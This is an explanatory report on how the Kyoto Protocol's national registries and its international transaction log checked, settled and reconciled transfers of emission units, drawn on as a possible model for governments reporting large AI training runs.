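# The Kyoto Protocol's national registries and international transaction log as a model for reporting AI training runs

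## National registries, the central log and what each did

The Kyoto Protocol is a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 1997 and that entered into force on 16 February 2005. It set binding emission limits for industrialised countries and let them trade parts of those limits with one another. Each country with a limit kept its own electronic database of tradable units, called a national registry. The secretariat of the parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), ran a central system, the international transaction log, which checked proposed transactions against the Kyoto rules before the registries completed them. Whether governments could combine national registries and a central checker for large AI training runs depends largely on which parts of the Kyoto system existed for sharing records and which existed only for trading units.

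A training run is one continuous computation, or a linked series, that produces or substantially changes an AI model. The usual measure of its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A reporting threshold is the total above which someone has to report the run, for instance 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. In a firm filing, the company reports directly to an international or supranational body. In a state declaration, a government reports on activity within its jurisdiction. In a hybrid registry, the arrangement closest to Kyoto's, firms report to national registries and a central system checks the national records.

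### Targets, units and the need for a shared record

Annex B of the Protocol gave each country an emissions target relative to a base year, which was 1990 for most countries. The targets listed in the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* range from a cut of 8% for the European Community and most of Europe to an increase of 10% for Iceland. Canada and Japan had to cut emissions by 6%, and Russia and Ukraine had targets equal to their base-year emissions. The United States had a target of a 7% cut but declared that it would not ratify the Protocol.

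The first commitment period ran from 2008 to 2012, and the target applied to the five years taken together. A country's total allowance, its assigned amount, was therefore:

assigned amount = 5 × (target as a share of base-year emissions) × (base-year emissions)

A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of minus 8% could emit 5 × 0.92 × 100 million = 460 million tonnes over the five-year period. Governments had agreed on the accounting rules at Marrakesh in November 2001 (decision 19/CP.7, UNFCCC's *Modalities for the accounting of assigned amounts under Article 7, paragraph 4*). Under those rules, a team of experts reviewed each country's calculation, the secretariat recorded the result, and the figure stayed fixed for the period. The country issued the same number of electronic units into its registry, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Every unit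 had a serial number giving its country of origin, commitment period and type.

There were four main types of Kyoto unit. Every unit stood for one tonne and counted towards a target, but each type was created in a different way.

| Kyoto unit | Where it came from | Effect on the total available to countries with targets |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned amount unit | A country issued it from its assigned amount | Made up the starting total |
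| Removal unit | A country issued it for carbon that its forests and land had taken up | Raised the total |
| Emission reduction unit | A country converted one of its own units to credit a project on its territory | None |
| Certified emission reduction | An international board issued it for a project in a country without a target | Raised the total |

The right-hand column explains a good deal about how strictly the rules treated each type. When a Japanese firm paid for a cleaner boiler in Poland, Poland took one of its existing units, added a project number to the serial number, changed the type code and handed it over. Poland's allowance fell by as much as Japan's rose. A similar project in India, which had no target, created a unit that had not existed before and so let the industrialised countries as a group emit one tonne more. For that reason such projects had to pass through outside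 auditors and an international executive board. (Forestry projects in developing countries earned two temporary variants of the credit, which expired.)

At the end of the period, each country had to set aside, or "retire", enough units to cover what it had emitted. A sale abroad lowered the seller's permitted emissions and raised the buyer's. If the seller's database still showed a unit after the buyer's database had added it, both countries could use the same tonne, and total emissions could exceed the treaty's limit. The Marrakesh rules therefore allowed each unit to be in only one account, in one registry, at any time. No country could verify this alone, because its registry contained only its own accounts. Governments also worried about overselling, in which a country sells so many units that it can no longer meet its own target. UNFCCC's *International Emissions Trading* gives this as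 the reason for the commitment period reserve, a minimum holding that each country had to keep in its own registry.

Training runs lack this feature. If two governments both recorded the same run because a company in one country had rented a data centre in the other, the worldwide count would be wrong, but neither government would have gained permission to do anything. This inference from how Kyoto units worked suggests that the original reason for a log does not by itself carry over to AI, so a central checker for training runs would need some other justification.

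### Who ran what

UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* counts thirty-eight governments that set up national registries. Each named an organisation to administer its registry. The Marrakesh rules required at least one holding account for the government and at least one for every firm it had authorised to hold units. Each registry also needed a retirement account, for units the country was using to meet its target, and several cancellation accounts, for units that nobody could use any longer. Anyone could look up the non-confidential information online, including the names of account holders and the list of authorised firms.

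For trade, the registries did roughly what a securities depository does for shares. Once two firms had agreed on a sale, the registries settled it by moving the units from the seller's account to the buyer's. The firms handled the price, payment and contract outside the system.

UNFCCC's *Modalities, rules and guidelines for emissions trading under Article 17*, which governments adopted in 2005, kept a state responsible for its own Kyoto obligations when it let firms trade, and required it to make sure that the firms' trading followed the rules. If the treaty's compliance body suspended a state from trading, for example because its registry or emissions inventory didn't meet the requirements, every firm with an account in its registry also lost the right to trade across borders until the state's eligibility was restored. A hybrid registry for training runs that copied this would make each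 government answer for what its AI companies filed, and would give the companies a stake in the quality of their government's registry.

Developing countries had no targets and did not need national registries, so the secretariat ran a separate registry for credits from projects in those countries. Official documents call it the CDM registry, after the clean development mechanism, the scheme for such projects. It issued credits when the scheme's executive board instructed it to, and forwarded them to accounts in national registries. Only project participants could hold accounts in the CDM registry, and they could not trade with one another there.

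This registry faced an early timing problem. In *Progress on the transaction log and data exchange standards*, a March 2003 note to the executive board, the UNFCCC secretariat warned that the first requests for credits might arrive by the middle of that year, well before the log existed. It proposed that the board issue credits provisionally and confirm them once the log's automated checks were running. It also suggested a promissory note from the board to reassure investors in the meantime.

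The log itself neither held units nor started transactions. The fullest description of its job is UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005), a note that the secretariat wrote for government negotiators. It divides registry business into nine kinds of transaction:

- issuing a unit
- converting it into a project unit
- transferring it to another registry
- cancelling it
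- replacing a temporary forestry credit
- retiring a unit
- carrying it over to the next commitment period
- changing the expiry date of a forestry credit
- moving a unit between two holding accounts in the same registry

The log verified the first eight because each changed the number of units that some country could use towards its target. It did not verify the ninth, which left every country's total the same. When one German power company sold units to another, for example, Germany had as many units as before, and under the Kyoto rules the sale was a matter for Germany alone.

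Where the log had authority over a transaction, it could reject the transaction but did not carry it out. A registry proposed the transaction, and the log checked it against the rules. The registry then moved the units if the proposal passed, and had to terminate the transaction if it broke a rule.

Kyoto accounting tracked the greenhouse gas inventory each country compiled separately from its holdings of units, and the log covered only the holdings. It did not measure emissions, and its checks relied on reference figures that other people had already established. For example, it could stop a country from issuing more units than its assigned amount only because experts had reviewed the base-year inventory, the Compliance Committee had dealt with any dispute, and the secretariat had entered the outcome in a separate database for the log to consult. If the reviewers had accepted a wrong inventory,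 the log would have enforced the wrong limit.

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, gave factories and power plants permits called EU allowances. From 2008 these allowances were Kyoto units that the Union had marked as valid for its own scheme, so a sale between a Spanish and an Italian firm had to satisfy both Kyoto's rules and the Union's stricter ones. The European Commission ran a supplementary transaction log to check the Union's rules. According to the 2005 note from UNFCCC, the two logs did not duplicate each other's work. The international log applied the Kyoto checks and then forwarded the proposal to the European log only if a registry in the European scheme was involved. The European log could also receive proposals for transfers within a single member state's registry, which the international log did not check. Other groups of states could set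 up supplementary logs for their own schemes, but the European one was the only example in 2005.

### From a web of links to a hub

Five of the founding decisions matter most. Each decision's label shows which session adopted it. "CP.7" means the seventh session of the Conference of the Parties to the parent convention, and "CMP.1" means the first session of the parties to the Kyoto Protocol.

Decision 19/CP.7, adopted in Marrakesh in 2001, required each state with an emissions target to keep a registry and required the secretariat to build a transaction log. In this version, a registry transferring units abroad would send its proposal to both the log and the receiving registry, and the two registries would exchange confirmations at the end.

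The following May, UNFCCC's *Registries under the Kyoto Protocol* (2002), a technical paper by the secretariat, diagrammed the resulting network and noted that the number of links would grow quickly as more countries joined. Directly connecting every pair among 38 national registries would take 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 links, plus 38 more to the log, whereas connecting them through a central hub would take only 38 in total.

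Cost was only one reason for a hub. In August 2002 Denmark, writing for the European Community, its member states and four candidate countries, asked that every message go through the log. The submission, which appears in UNFCCC's *Possible technical standards for national registries, the clean development mechanism registry* (2002), conceded that the extra messages would slow the system somewhat while improving accuracy. Its main aim was to prevent two directly connected registries from completing a transfer without notifying the log, whether by accident or by design.

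Forty-five representatives of governments and organisations met in New Delhi on 19 and 20 October 2002. UNFCCC's *Report on intersessional consultations on registries* (2002) records their view that all data exchange between registries should pass through a central hub. A few days later, in the same city, the Conference of the Parties made this a rule in Decision 24/CP.8. The published text requires registries to communicate through "a central communications hub integrated with the transaction log".

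From then on, a registry in Tokyo had no direct connection to one in Paris. It sent each proposed transfer to the log, which passed it on. This gave the secretariat a complete record of cross-border traffic and a natural place to check that each message came from the registry named as its sender. But if the log went down, every transfer between countries would stop. The European states had anticipated this and asked for the log to be available 24 hours a day, all year round, though they proposed no minimum availability for national registries. The adopted text included only a weaker provision that all the systems should keep their scheduled downtime to a minimum.

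Decision 16/CP.10 of December 2004, UNFCCC's *Issues relating to registry systems under Article 7, paragraph 4*, recognised supplementary logs such as the European one. It also made the secretariat, as administrator of the international log, responsible for common operating procedures. These covered standard tests that a registry had to go through, independent assessment reports on each registry, coordinated reconciliation (the routine comparison of a registry's holdings with the log's own record) and a procedure for changing the technical specifications. Canada and the European states had both asked in 2002 for some standing body of registry administrators. The secretariat convened one, and UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log* dates that body's first meeting to April 2006.

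All of this remained provisional until the Protocol took effect, because the parties to the parent convention could only recommend rules for a treaty not yet in force. At their first session, in Montreal at the end of 2005, the parties to the Protocol adopted the Marrakesh accounting rules as decision 13/CMP.1 and the New Delhi design requirements as decision 12/CMP.1. They also asked the secretariat to have the log ready for registries to connect by April 2007, more than five years after the order to build it.

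### Why states kept their own registries

Governments built 38 registries, although a single world registry with an account for each government and firm would have needed no hub and no messages between databases. The negotiating papers of 2002 and 2003 partly explain this choice.

One reason was domestic policy. According to the secretariat's technical paper, a country with no interest in trading could manage with a very simple registry that issued and retired units. A country that let firms trade, ran its own emissions market or wanted to restrict which units came in and went out needed a much more elaborate one. The 24 governments that answered a UNFCCC questionnaire indicated that they would consider using the same registry for their Kyoto accounts and any domestic trading scheme they set up. The United Kingdom already had a registry for its domestic scheme and expected to use it for Kyoto,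 but most of the others had barely begun work on theirs. Registries would therefore be part of how governments regulated their own industry, and most respondents expected a government agency to maintain them.

Governments did not have to build their national registries alone, though. Many of those that replied were thinking of consolidating their registries with others or cooperating in some other way, and most of these were in the European Union or hoping to join. The Marrakesh rules allowed countries to share a system as long as each country's registry remained distinct within it. Governments insisted on legal control over their own accounts but cared less about having separate software.

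Some states also resisted technical standards that would limit their control over their registries. A 2002 proposal would have required each registry to take its own measures to prevent breaches of the commitment period reserve and of certain limits on forestry units. In its August submission to the UNFCCC, Australia objected that this concerned how a state managed its registry, whereas the negotiators' mandate covered only the exchange of data between registries. Australia thought it was enough for the log to detect a breach and notify both sides. Canada also wanted the requirement deleted, arguing that units from a transfer in breach could not be used to meet a target anyway. The European states, by contrast, wanted binding standards for the registry features on which the log's performance depended, and optional standards to improve the rest.

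Each camp got part of what it wanted. The New Delhi draft listed the independent design of registries among its principles, without qualification. By 29 October, negotiators had added a condition, in UNFCCC's *Technical standards for data exchange between registry systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2002), that a registry must at minimum be consistent with the common standards for exchanging data. The adopted text also required each registry to run automated internal checks and prevent transactions that broke the rules, but it did not list the specific limits those checks had to cover. A state could choose its own hardware, software and rules for firms, provided that its messages met the common standards.

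The thirty-eight databases had different builders, so they could work together only if they all used the same format for serial numbers and the same definition of a finished transfer. Canada thought common data elements would suffice and saw no need for standards that made the computer languages compatible. The technical paper had noted that differing formats would require translation, and that a single format on every link would be more efficient. Decision 24/CP.8 adopted a common language for each type of message, independent of any software vendor and able to carry non-Roman characters. Serial numbers were to start with the two-letter country codes of the International Organization for Standardization. The European states pointed out that the European Union, a party to the Protocol in its own right through the European Community, was not a country. The code "EU" had been set aside for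 such cases.

In the questionnaire, governments mentioned share depositories, company registers, systems for exchanging value added tax information, and markets in sulphur dioxide, milk and manure as possible models. The secretariat thought the depositories especially instructive because several of them had recently agreed on standards for cross-border transfers. But it noted that when a share changes hands across a border, only the ownership right moves and the security stays in its home depository. Shares of the same kind also have no individual serial numbers. A Kyoto unit, by contrast, had its own number and moved from one country's database to another's, so the system had to track each block of units individually. A record of a training run differs from both because it describes an event with a place and a date, and nobody needs to transfer it to settle a debt.

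Firms gave their views on the design in Geneva on 6 February 2003, at a workshop that the International Emissions Trading Association and the California Climate Action Registry held for 18 government and 33 industry representatives. The organisers' memo, IETA/CCAR's *GHG Registries* (2003), describes registries as a government monopoly because each jurisdiction has only one. Several speakers wanted governments to run that monopoly on existing financial market infrastructure, which they expected to be far cheaper than starting from nothing. Representatives of Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, accepted that an international log might be a political requirement but saw no need for a second one at European level. They argued that securities already crossed borders safely and in much greater volume. Some participants also warned that the extra confirmation step, which financial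 markets did not have, would force costly changes to existing systems.

The European log was meant to apply the Union's own rules to transactions that the Kyoto checks would have let through. The objection overlooks this purpose, though it has some force for a pure trading system. A lawyer at the workshop suggested giving the European log a larger role, with national registries in Europe communicating with the international log only through it. A British official replied that this was outside the European log's remit, and that many member states might not want their government-to-government deals passing through a European Union system.

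The lawyers at the same meeting were more concerned with what happened inside each country. Because the log did not cover transfers between private accounts in the same registry, IETA/CCAR reported, the state had to guarantee the integrity of those accounts through legislation, conditions on authorisation, an access agreement with each firm, or some mixture of the three. The treaty rules could determine which account a unit was in but not who owned it, since ownership depended on the contract and on national civil law, and some national laws might not recognise ownership of an intangible thing like a Kyoto unit. Connecting two registries therefore also meant connecting two legal systems, which a message standard could not do.

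## How the log checked a transfer

If a Spanish power company agreed to sell 10,000 Kyoto units to a Japanese trading house, the two countries' registries would settle the sale by exchanging a series of messages with the log.

Three documents describe the procedure at different dates, and they differ on some of the steps. UNFCCC's *Data Exchange Standards for Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2003) outlines what the systems had to do. The 2005 UNFCCC note for negotiators lists 140 checks, numbered as in a draft of the technical standards dated 3 November 2004, and does not reflect the decisions that governments adopted that December. UNFCCC's *Data Exchange Standards for Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2013), a specification for programmers, lists the checks by four-digit response code instead. The 2004 draft already used many of the same codes, so a rule is easier to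 trace between versions by its response code than by its check number.

### From proposal to confirmation

In the 2005 version, the Spanish company's sale went through six steps:

1. The company asked its national registry to make the transfer. The registry wrote a proposal giving the type of transaction, the type, quantity and serial numbers of the units, and the accounts they would leave and enter. It could test the message internally before sending it to the log.
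2. The log ran its technical checks, which established that the message was genuine and readable. It then ran its policy checks, which compared the transfer with the Kyoto rules.
3. Because Spain took part in the European Union's Emissions Trading System, the log forwarded the proposal to the European log, which ran its own checks and returned the result.
4. If neither log found a fault, the international log sent the proposal to the Japanese registry, marked as having passed. The Japanese registry could accept or reject it. If it accepted, it credited the units to the buyer's account.
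5. The Japanese registry reported its acceptance to the Spanish one through the log, which at this stage made only technical checks.
6. The Spanish registry removed the units from the seller's account and confirmed this to the log. Both logs then updated their own records.

Proposals could carry extra codes that had meaning only in the European scheme. The international log checked that these codes were valid and passed them on, leaving the European log to check their substance.

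In step 4, the receiving registry had the right to reject a proposal. Some governments wanted to restrict which units entered their country, and this let them do so without using the log to enforce a national policy.

Once the Japanese registry had accepted the transfer, the Spanish registry had to complete its side and could no longer terminate the transaction. The UNFCCC calls this the "point of no return." Without such a rule, Japan might have added the units while Spain backed out and kept them.

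Even in a successful transfer, both national databases briefly showed the units between steps 4 and 6. Neither country could use them twice, though, because the log's own record still placed them in Spain and marked them as part of an open transaction. The log's checks would have caught an attempt by Japan to sell the units on, because Japan did not hold them in that record, or by Spain to sell them to someone else, because they were already in use.

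The order in which the databases changed differs between the three documents:

| Document | Changed first | Changed second | Changed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, 2003 | Buyer's registry | Log | Seller's registry |
| UNFCCC, 2005 | Buyer's registry | Seller's registry | Log |
| UNFCCC, 2013 | Log | European log, if involved | Both registries |

In the 2013 version, the Japanese registry still accepted or rejected the transfer, but it did not credit anything yet. The international log first recorded the transfer as complete. If the European log was involved, it did the same and reported back. The international log then sent both registries an instruction to update their accounts.

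The likely reason for the change is a weakness in the earlier order. Suppose the Japanese registry credited the units but its acceptance never reached the log. After 24 hours without an answer, the log would cancel the transfer, but the units would remain in the Japanese account. Under the 2013 order, neither registry changed its accounts until the log had recorded the transfer, after which the transfer could no longer lapse. The 2003 specification had already called for the log's data to be the "single, full and final record" of holdings and transactions, but the earlier order let a registry change its accounts before the log recorded the transfer.

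### When a transfer failed or stalled

If a check failed, the log sent the Spanish registry a message with the response code for the broken rule. The registry then had to terminate the transaction, but it could correct the problem and try again. The log ran its checks one category at a time and stopped after the first category with a failure, so if a proposal had a badly formatted serial number and an ineligible seller, the first message would report only the serial number.

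A transaction also succeeded or failed as a whole. The UNFCCC's 2003 specification ruled out partial termination and partial cancellation, so the log could not approve the valid part of a proposal and reject the rest.

A registry was still technically able to ignore a refusal and change its own database. The log's records would not include the change, and reconciliation was supposed to find the mismatch. Until then, any later transaction with those units would fail.

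The rules set two time limits for responses. When one system sent a message to another, it waited 60 seconds for an acknowledgement before treating the attempt as failed, and the log would then resend the message several times. The acknowledgement meant only that the message had arrived in a readable form. The receiving registry had to answer the proposal itself within 24 hours of the log receiving it.

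According to UNFCCC, the log checked every hour for open transactions in which it had received no message for 24 hours. It cancelled them, released the units for other uses and notified the registries. The administrators were supposed to find out what had gone wrong and, if the parties still wanted the transfer, start it again as a new transaction. A registry that no longer had a proposal's current status could query the log for it at any time.

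These deadlines depended on the systems' clocks matching. All the systems recorded times in Greenwich Mean Time and synchronised their clocks with public time servers, and the log could request the current time from any registry.

### The technical checks

Of the 140 checks in the 2005 list, 46 were technical. They fell into five groups.

The log first checked the sender's identity by looking for a recognised electronic certificate and confirming that the registry named in the proposal had sent it. If either test failed, the log stopped without returning a response code, because the sender's identity was unverified. The log also checked which version of the standards the sender was using. It accepted small differences between versions, but a registry on an outdated major version had to be reprogrammed before it could trade.

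By 2013, messages had to pass through several layers of security before the log checked them. Each registry had a fixed internet address, and the log's firewall admitted connections only from addresses on its list. Dedicated hardware at both ends maintained a permanent encrypted link. That link identified the site, but several registries could share a site, so the UNFCCC required a second layer of certificates to show which registry was sending.

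The message viability check required the log to process a message within 24 hours of its submission. If the log's database had been down for longer than that, the log would discard the old proposals in its queue when the database came back.

**Registry status.** Both registries had to be operating. The 2004 draft had three settings: full operation, reconciliation only and not operating. By 2013 there were eight, mostly because administrators had found it useful to distinguish between refusing a message and holding it for later. For example, a registry closing for an hour of maintenance could have its proposals queued, while one that had shut down permanently would have them refused.

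About half the technical checks were for data integrity. They covered the contents of the message, such as whether each code existed, whether a project credit had a project number, and whether a temporary forestry credit had an expiry date. The date on the proposal could not be in the future or more than two weeks old. To save space, registries listed units in blocks, giving only the first and last serial number of each block. The log checked that the last number was not lower than the first. Under the 2013 specification, blocks also could not overlap, and a transfer could contain no more than 3,000 of them.

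The check on account numbers was one of the weakest. The log verified that the proposal contained a number of the right length for the seller's account and another for the buyer's. Because it did not keep a list of firms' accounts, it could not confirm that the registry had entered the intended account, according to the 2005 note. The 2013 version compares government accounts, but not company accounts, with a list that governments had supplied.

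The identity checks had a similar limit. They established that a message came from the Spanish registry, but the log could not check who had logged in to that registry and ordered the transfer. A proposal from a thief using a stolen password would look the same as any other.

Every transaction had an identification number and a status, and the log checked that messages came in a valid order. A new proposal needed an unused number. A registry could not complete a transaction that it had already completed or that the log had refused or cancelled. Only the receiving registry could accept or reject a transfer, and once it had accepted, the sending registry could not terminate it.

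The log originally answered an out-of-order message with an error code. From the March 2009 version onwards, it recorded such messages for later investigation without replying, and the UNFCCC told registries to do the same.

### The policy checks

The remaining 94 checks applied the Kyoto rules. Fifteen covered every transaction except the issue of new units, which had no earlier record to compare against. Each of the others applied to one type of transaction, and six were for transfers abroad.

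The general checks compared the proposal with the log's own records. For the Spanish sale, the most important were these:

- Spain's registry held the units (check 49 in the 2005 list, response code 4003).
- The units were not in another transaction (check 56, code 4010).
- Nobody had cancelled them (check 57, code 4011).
- Nobody had retired them (check 58, code 4012).

The 2013 specification keeps all four rules under the same codes. Together they dealt with the double counting that had led governments to order a log. They worked because the log had recorded every unit since its creation and could look up where each one was. It also compared the details in each serial number with its own copy, so a registry could not change a unit's type during a transfer without being detected.

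If reconciliation had found a disagreement about a unit, the log blocked that unit until the administrators had resolved it. The holder could not sell the unit in the meantime, so registries had a practical reason to sort out their records.

The log then checked whether the sending country (check 88) and the receiving country (check 90) were allowed to trade. Each had to meet six eligibility criteria, including requirements for its registry and emissions inventory. A separate check blocked sales by a country that the compliance body had suspended for missing its target in the previous commitment period.

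The eligibility rules had exceptions. Credits leaving the registry for projects in developing countries did not need an eligible state at either end, because their delivery to project participants did not count as emissions trading. A country could also make the first delivery of certain project units while meeting only three of the six criteria, if an international supervisory committee had overseen the project. The 2013 version also lets an ineligible country send units to the account for cancelling wrongly issued project credits. Without this exception, the rule against trading would have prevented a correction that reduced the number of units in circulation.

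Most of the other changes between the two versions were similar repairs. One new rule stopped registries from using an ordinary transfer to put units into a retirement or cancellation account, where special checks applied. Another stopped a registry from cancelling more units than a notice from the log required. The 2013 revision also added a check on transfers of project credits valid for the second commitment period, which began that year.

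Registries were supposed to catch many of these problems themselves. In its 2003 specification, the UNFCCC expected each registry to have checks that covered the log's rules. Ten years later, it only recommended similar checks, to reduce the number of refusals. Before going live, a registry had to pass tests with simulated partners, but it did not have to show how it would handle deliberately wrong data.

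### Where the reference figures came from

The log's own records showed whether Spain held a unit. The log got Spain's assigned amount and eligibility to trade from the compilation and accounting database, the secretariat's separate record of reviewed figures.

Each state first submitted a report with its base-year inventory and the calculation of its assigned amount. An expert team reviewed the report and tried to settle any problems with the government. If a problem remained, the team referred it to the Compliance Committee, which could accept the team's correction, make its own or drop the matter. The secretariat then entered the official figure in the database next to the state's own, and an automatic link immediately sent the official figure to the log.

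This happened again every year on a smaller scale. States reported their latest emissions and their unit transactions for the previous calendar year. The reviewers could compare those transactions with totals from the log, which in turn used the results of the reviews.

The database supplied five kinds of official figure: the assigned amount, the commitment period reserve, the net effect of forestry and land use, eligibility to trade, and the number of units that a country could carry over to the next period. A country became eligible by default 16 months after submitting its first report unless the Compliance Committee had found that it did not meet the criteria, so a slow review could not keep a country out of the market indefinitely.

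For a project in a developing country, the auditor's figure became final after 15 days unless the executive board opened a review. The log received that figure and blocked the CDM registry from issuing more credits than that.

Projects in industrialised countries followed one of two tracks, and the log could check the number of units a project had earned under only one of them. Under the second track, the supervisory committee confirmed the number and the log enforced it. Under the first, a state that met all the eligibility criteria could verify its own projects. The log still checked that the state was eligible and that the units had a project number, but it could not check the quantity because, according to UNFCCC, there was "no independent source of information" on the right amount. A central log for training runs would likewise be unable to check any figure whose only source was a government's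 own declaration.

The log used the same software and handled the same type of unit on both tracks. It could make the second-track checks because someone outside the government had produced a number for it to use. The first track had a gap because no one outside the government had done so.

### The commitment period reserve

Check 91 compared what the selling country would have left after a sale with its commitment period reserve. The reserve was the lower of two amounts:

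- 90% of the country's assigned amount
- five times its emissions in the latest annual inventory

Consider a country with an assigned amount of 500 million units and annual emissions of 80 million tonnes:

90% × 500 million = 450 million

5 × 80 million = 400 million

The reserve is the lower figure, 400 million. If the country's registry holds 430 million units, it may transfer 430 − 400 = 30 million abroad. A proposal to transfer 35 million would leave only 395 million, so the log would reject the entire transfer. The country could then submit a new proposal for 30 million.

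The second amount is a rough forecast of what the country will need. If it continues to emit 80 million tonnes a year, it will have to retire 400 million units for the five years, and the rule requires it to hold that many in its registry. A country with lower emissions needs fewer units and can sell more. At 50 million tonnes a year, the reserve in this example would be 250 million units.

The 90% limit matters for countries with high emissions. Under the forecast alone, a country that emitted 110 million tonnes a year would need to hold 550 million units, more than its whole assigned amount of 500 million, and could not sell any without first buying more. The 90% limit caps its reserve at 450 million, which leaves some room to trade. In this example, the cap applies when annual emissions pass 90 million tonnes, since five times 90 million is 450 million.

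For the comparison, the log counted all the units in the country's registry that were valid for the period, whether they belonged to the government or to firms. This included units the country had bought abroad and units it had already retired, but not cancelled or expired units. If the country was more than 30 days late with a required cancellation, the log also deducted the units the country should have cancelled.

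The reserve applied to the whole registry, so the log could refuse a company's sale of its own units because other sellers had already used up the amount the country could transfer. The log compared only totals, so the government had to manage this problem.

A country could also fall below its reserve without selling anything. Suppose the next inventory puts emissions at 88 million tonnes instead of 80 million. The reserve rises to 440 million units, and a registry holding 430 million is 10 million short. Cancelling units could have the same effect, because the log did not apply the reserve check to cancellations.

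In either case the log sent the country a notice with the size of the shortfall and a 30-day deadline. The country could buy units, or issue more if it had not yet issued its full assigned amount. The log rejected the country's ordinary transfers abroad until the country had restored the reserve. If the shortfall remained after 30 days, the log reported this to the registry, and the expert reviewers could take it to the Compliance Committee.

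Project units under the second track were again an exception. Their first transfer abroad did not count against the reserve because the supervisory committee had already confirmed a matching cut in emissions. The transfer left the country with fewer units, but because of the cut it needed fewer to cover its emissions.

The fifteen countries that made up the European Union before its 2004 enlargement also shared a reserve. The 2013 specification required the log to check transfers against this shared reserve as well as the national ones. If the group fell short, the log notified all fifteen registries, and one or more of them had to acquire the missing units.

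### Nine transaction types, eight of them checked

The 2003 specification had six types of transaction. Governments agreed on temporary forestry credits that December, and these needed two more types, one to replace a credit and one to change its expiry date. The ninth type, a move between holding accounts in the same registry, existed for regional schemes such as the European Union's.

The log ran more checks on some types than on others. The right-hand column gives the number of specific checks in the 2005 list, which the log ran in addition to the technical and general checks.

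| Transaction | Main limit that the log applied | Specific checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing units | Assigned amount, forestry limits or the executive board's instruction | 16 |
| Converting a unit into a project unit | Quantity confirmed by the supervisory committee, for second-track projects only | 10 |
| Transfer to another registry | Eligibility of both states and the reserve | 6 |
| Cancellation | Correct type of account and, where the rules required the cancellation, a valid notice | 9 |
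| Replacing a temporary forestry credit | One replacement unit for each credit | 20 |
| Retirement | Temporary forestry credits up to 1% of the assigned amount | 6 |
| Carry-over to the next period | Quantity stated in the log's notice | 9 |
| Change of expiry date | The new official date | 3 |
| Move between holding accounts in one registry | None | 0 |

Temporary forestry credits account for the largest number of checks in the table, 20, though they were one of the less common kinds of unit. The market's main transfers needed six. If a forest burned down or a project stopped reporting, the holder of the credits had to replace them with other units. The log therefore had to check which project the credits came from, why they needed replacing and whether anyone had already replaced them.

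Holders usually chose when to make a transaction, but some transactions had a deadline. For example, if a country's forests had released more carbon than they took up, the log sent its registry a notice with the number of units to cancel within 30 days. The registry included the notice's reference number in each cancellation so the log could add up the units and report whether the country had cancelled enough.

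The last row of the table is empty because sales between firms in the same country did not change the national total. They did not change the log's record either, because the log tracked each unit's registry and type of account, and both stayed the same when a unit moved from one German firm's holding account to another's. To check such sales, the log would have needed a list of every firm's account in 38 countries, and governments had not shared that information.

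In 2005, the international log only passed proposals for sales within a European registry on to the European log. By 2013, the UNFCCC also required it to confirm that the units were available and, if a company was selling only part of a block, to divide the block before forwarding the proposal. The European log decided whether the sale could go ahead.

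## Disagreeing records and broken rules

The log could refuse a transaction, but only a state's own administrator could change the database of that state's registry. A registry's records could therefore differ from the log's because of a software fault, a lost message or a decision to ignore a refusal. The response to a discrepancy began with an automatic comparison of the two databases and could end with a hearing before a treaty committee.

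### Comparing the databases

In its 2005 note, UNFCCC divided reconciliation into three stages:

1. The log and the registry compared total holdings for each type of unit and each type of account. This involved little data, so they could do it often.
2. If a total disagreed, they compared the serial numbers of the units behind it.
3. If particular serial numbers disagreed, they compared their records of past transactions and database changes, to find out which system had departed from the technical standards.

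The administrator of the system at fault then corrected its database by hand and kept a record of the correction. In principle, that system could be the log itself, which is slightly at odds with the 2003 specification, since it treats the log's data as the final record.

The first stage misses errors that cancel out. Suppose Austria holds units 1 to 100. It sells the last ten to Norway and buys ten units of the same type from Japan, numbered 501 to 510. Because of a fault, its registry neither removes the units it sold nor adds the ones it bought.

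| | Log's record of Austria | Austria's own registry |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian units | 1–90 | 1–100 |
| Japanese units | 501–510 | None |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The totals match, even though Austria's registry still lists ten units that now belong to a Norwegian account and is missing ten that an Austrian buyer has paid for. The second stage compares serial numbers and finds all twenty discrepancies, so the UNFCCC wanted registries to go through it regularly, even when the totals agreed.

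By 2012 reconciliation took place every night. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2012) uses the share of reconciliations that found a mismatch as an indicator of how accurately registries kept their records. According to the 2011 report, there were no mismatches in June 2011. The indicator was rough, because a single technical incident could cause mismatches between 29 registries and the log on the same night.

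Registries did not always keep track of which units reconciliation had called into question, and sometimes proposed transactions that included them. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2010) lists such proposals as 10% of the causes of terminated transactions and attributes them to poor coordination between trading and reconciliation within the registry systems.

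### When a registry ignored a refusal

Suppose a country had already issued its whole assigned amount, and its registry created another million units even though the log had rejected the proposal. The log's database would not contain the new units, so the next reconciliation would show that the registry's total was a million too high. If the country tried to sell, retire or cancel the extra units, the log would reject those proposals too.

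Going ahead with a refused sale abroad would have even less effect. The buyer's registry would never receive the proposal, so the seller would only delete units from its own database.

Most of the damage would therefore have stayed inside the country. Domestic sales outside the European scheme bypassed the log, so one firm could presumably have sold the extra units to another, and the buyer might have discovered the problem only when it tried to sell them abroad.

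If the registry still did not correct its records, the problem became public. UNFCCC decision 16/CP.10 instructed the log's administrator to publish up-to-date information on units with unresolved discrepancies or mismatches, and on required actions that a registry had failed to complete in time. The administrator also gave this information to the expert teams that reviewed each country's annual report.

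When reviewers could not settle a problem with the government, they raised a "question of implementation", the treaty's term for a possible breach, and the Compliance Committee took it up. The committee could correct the country's figures, and the secretariat then recorded the corrected figures as official. The central bodies could stop the million units from counting, but they could not delete them from the country's registry.

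### The annual assessment

A registry had to pass an independent assessment before it connected to the log, and it underwent a lighter one every year afterward. Each state described any changes to its registry in its national inventory report. It also submitted standard tables of its holdings and transactions for the previous calendar year, which the secretariat compared with the log's data. Assessors reviewed the material, raised problems with the state and passed their conclusions to the expert review teams.

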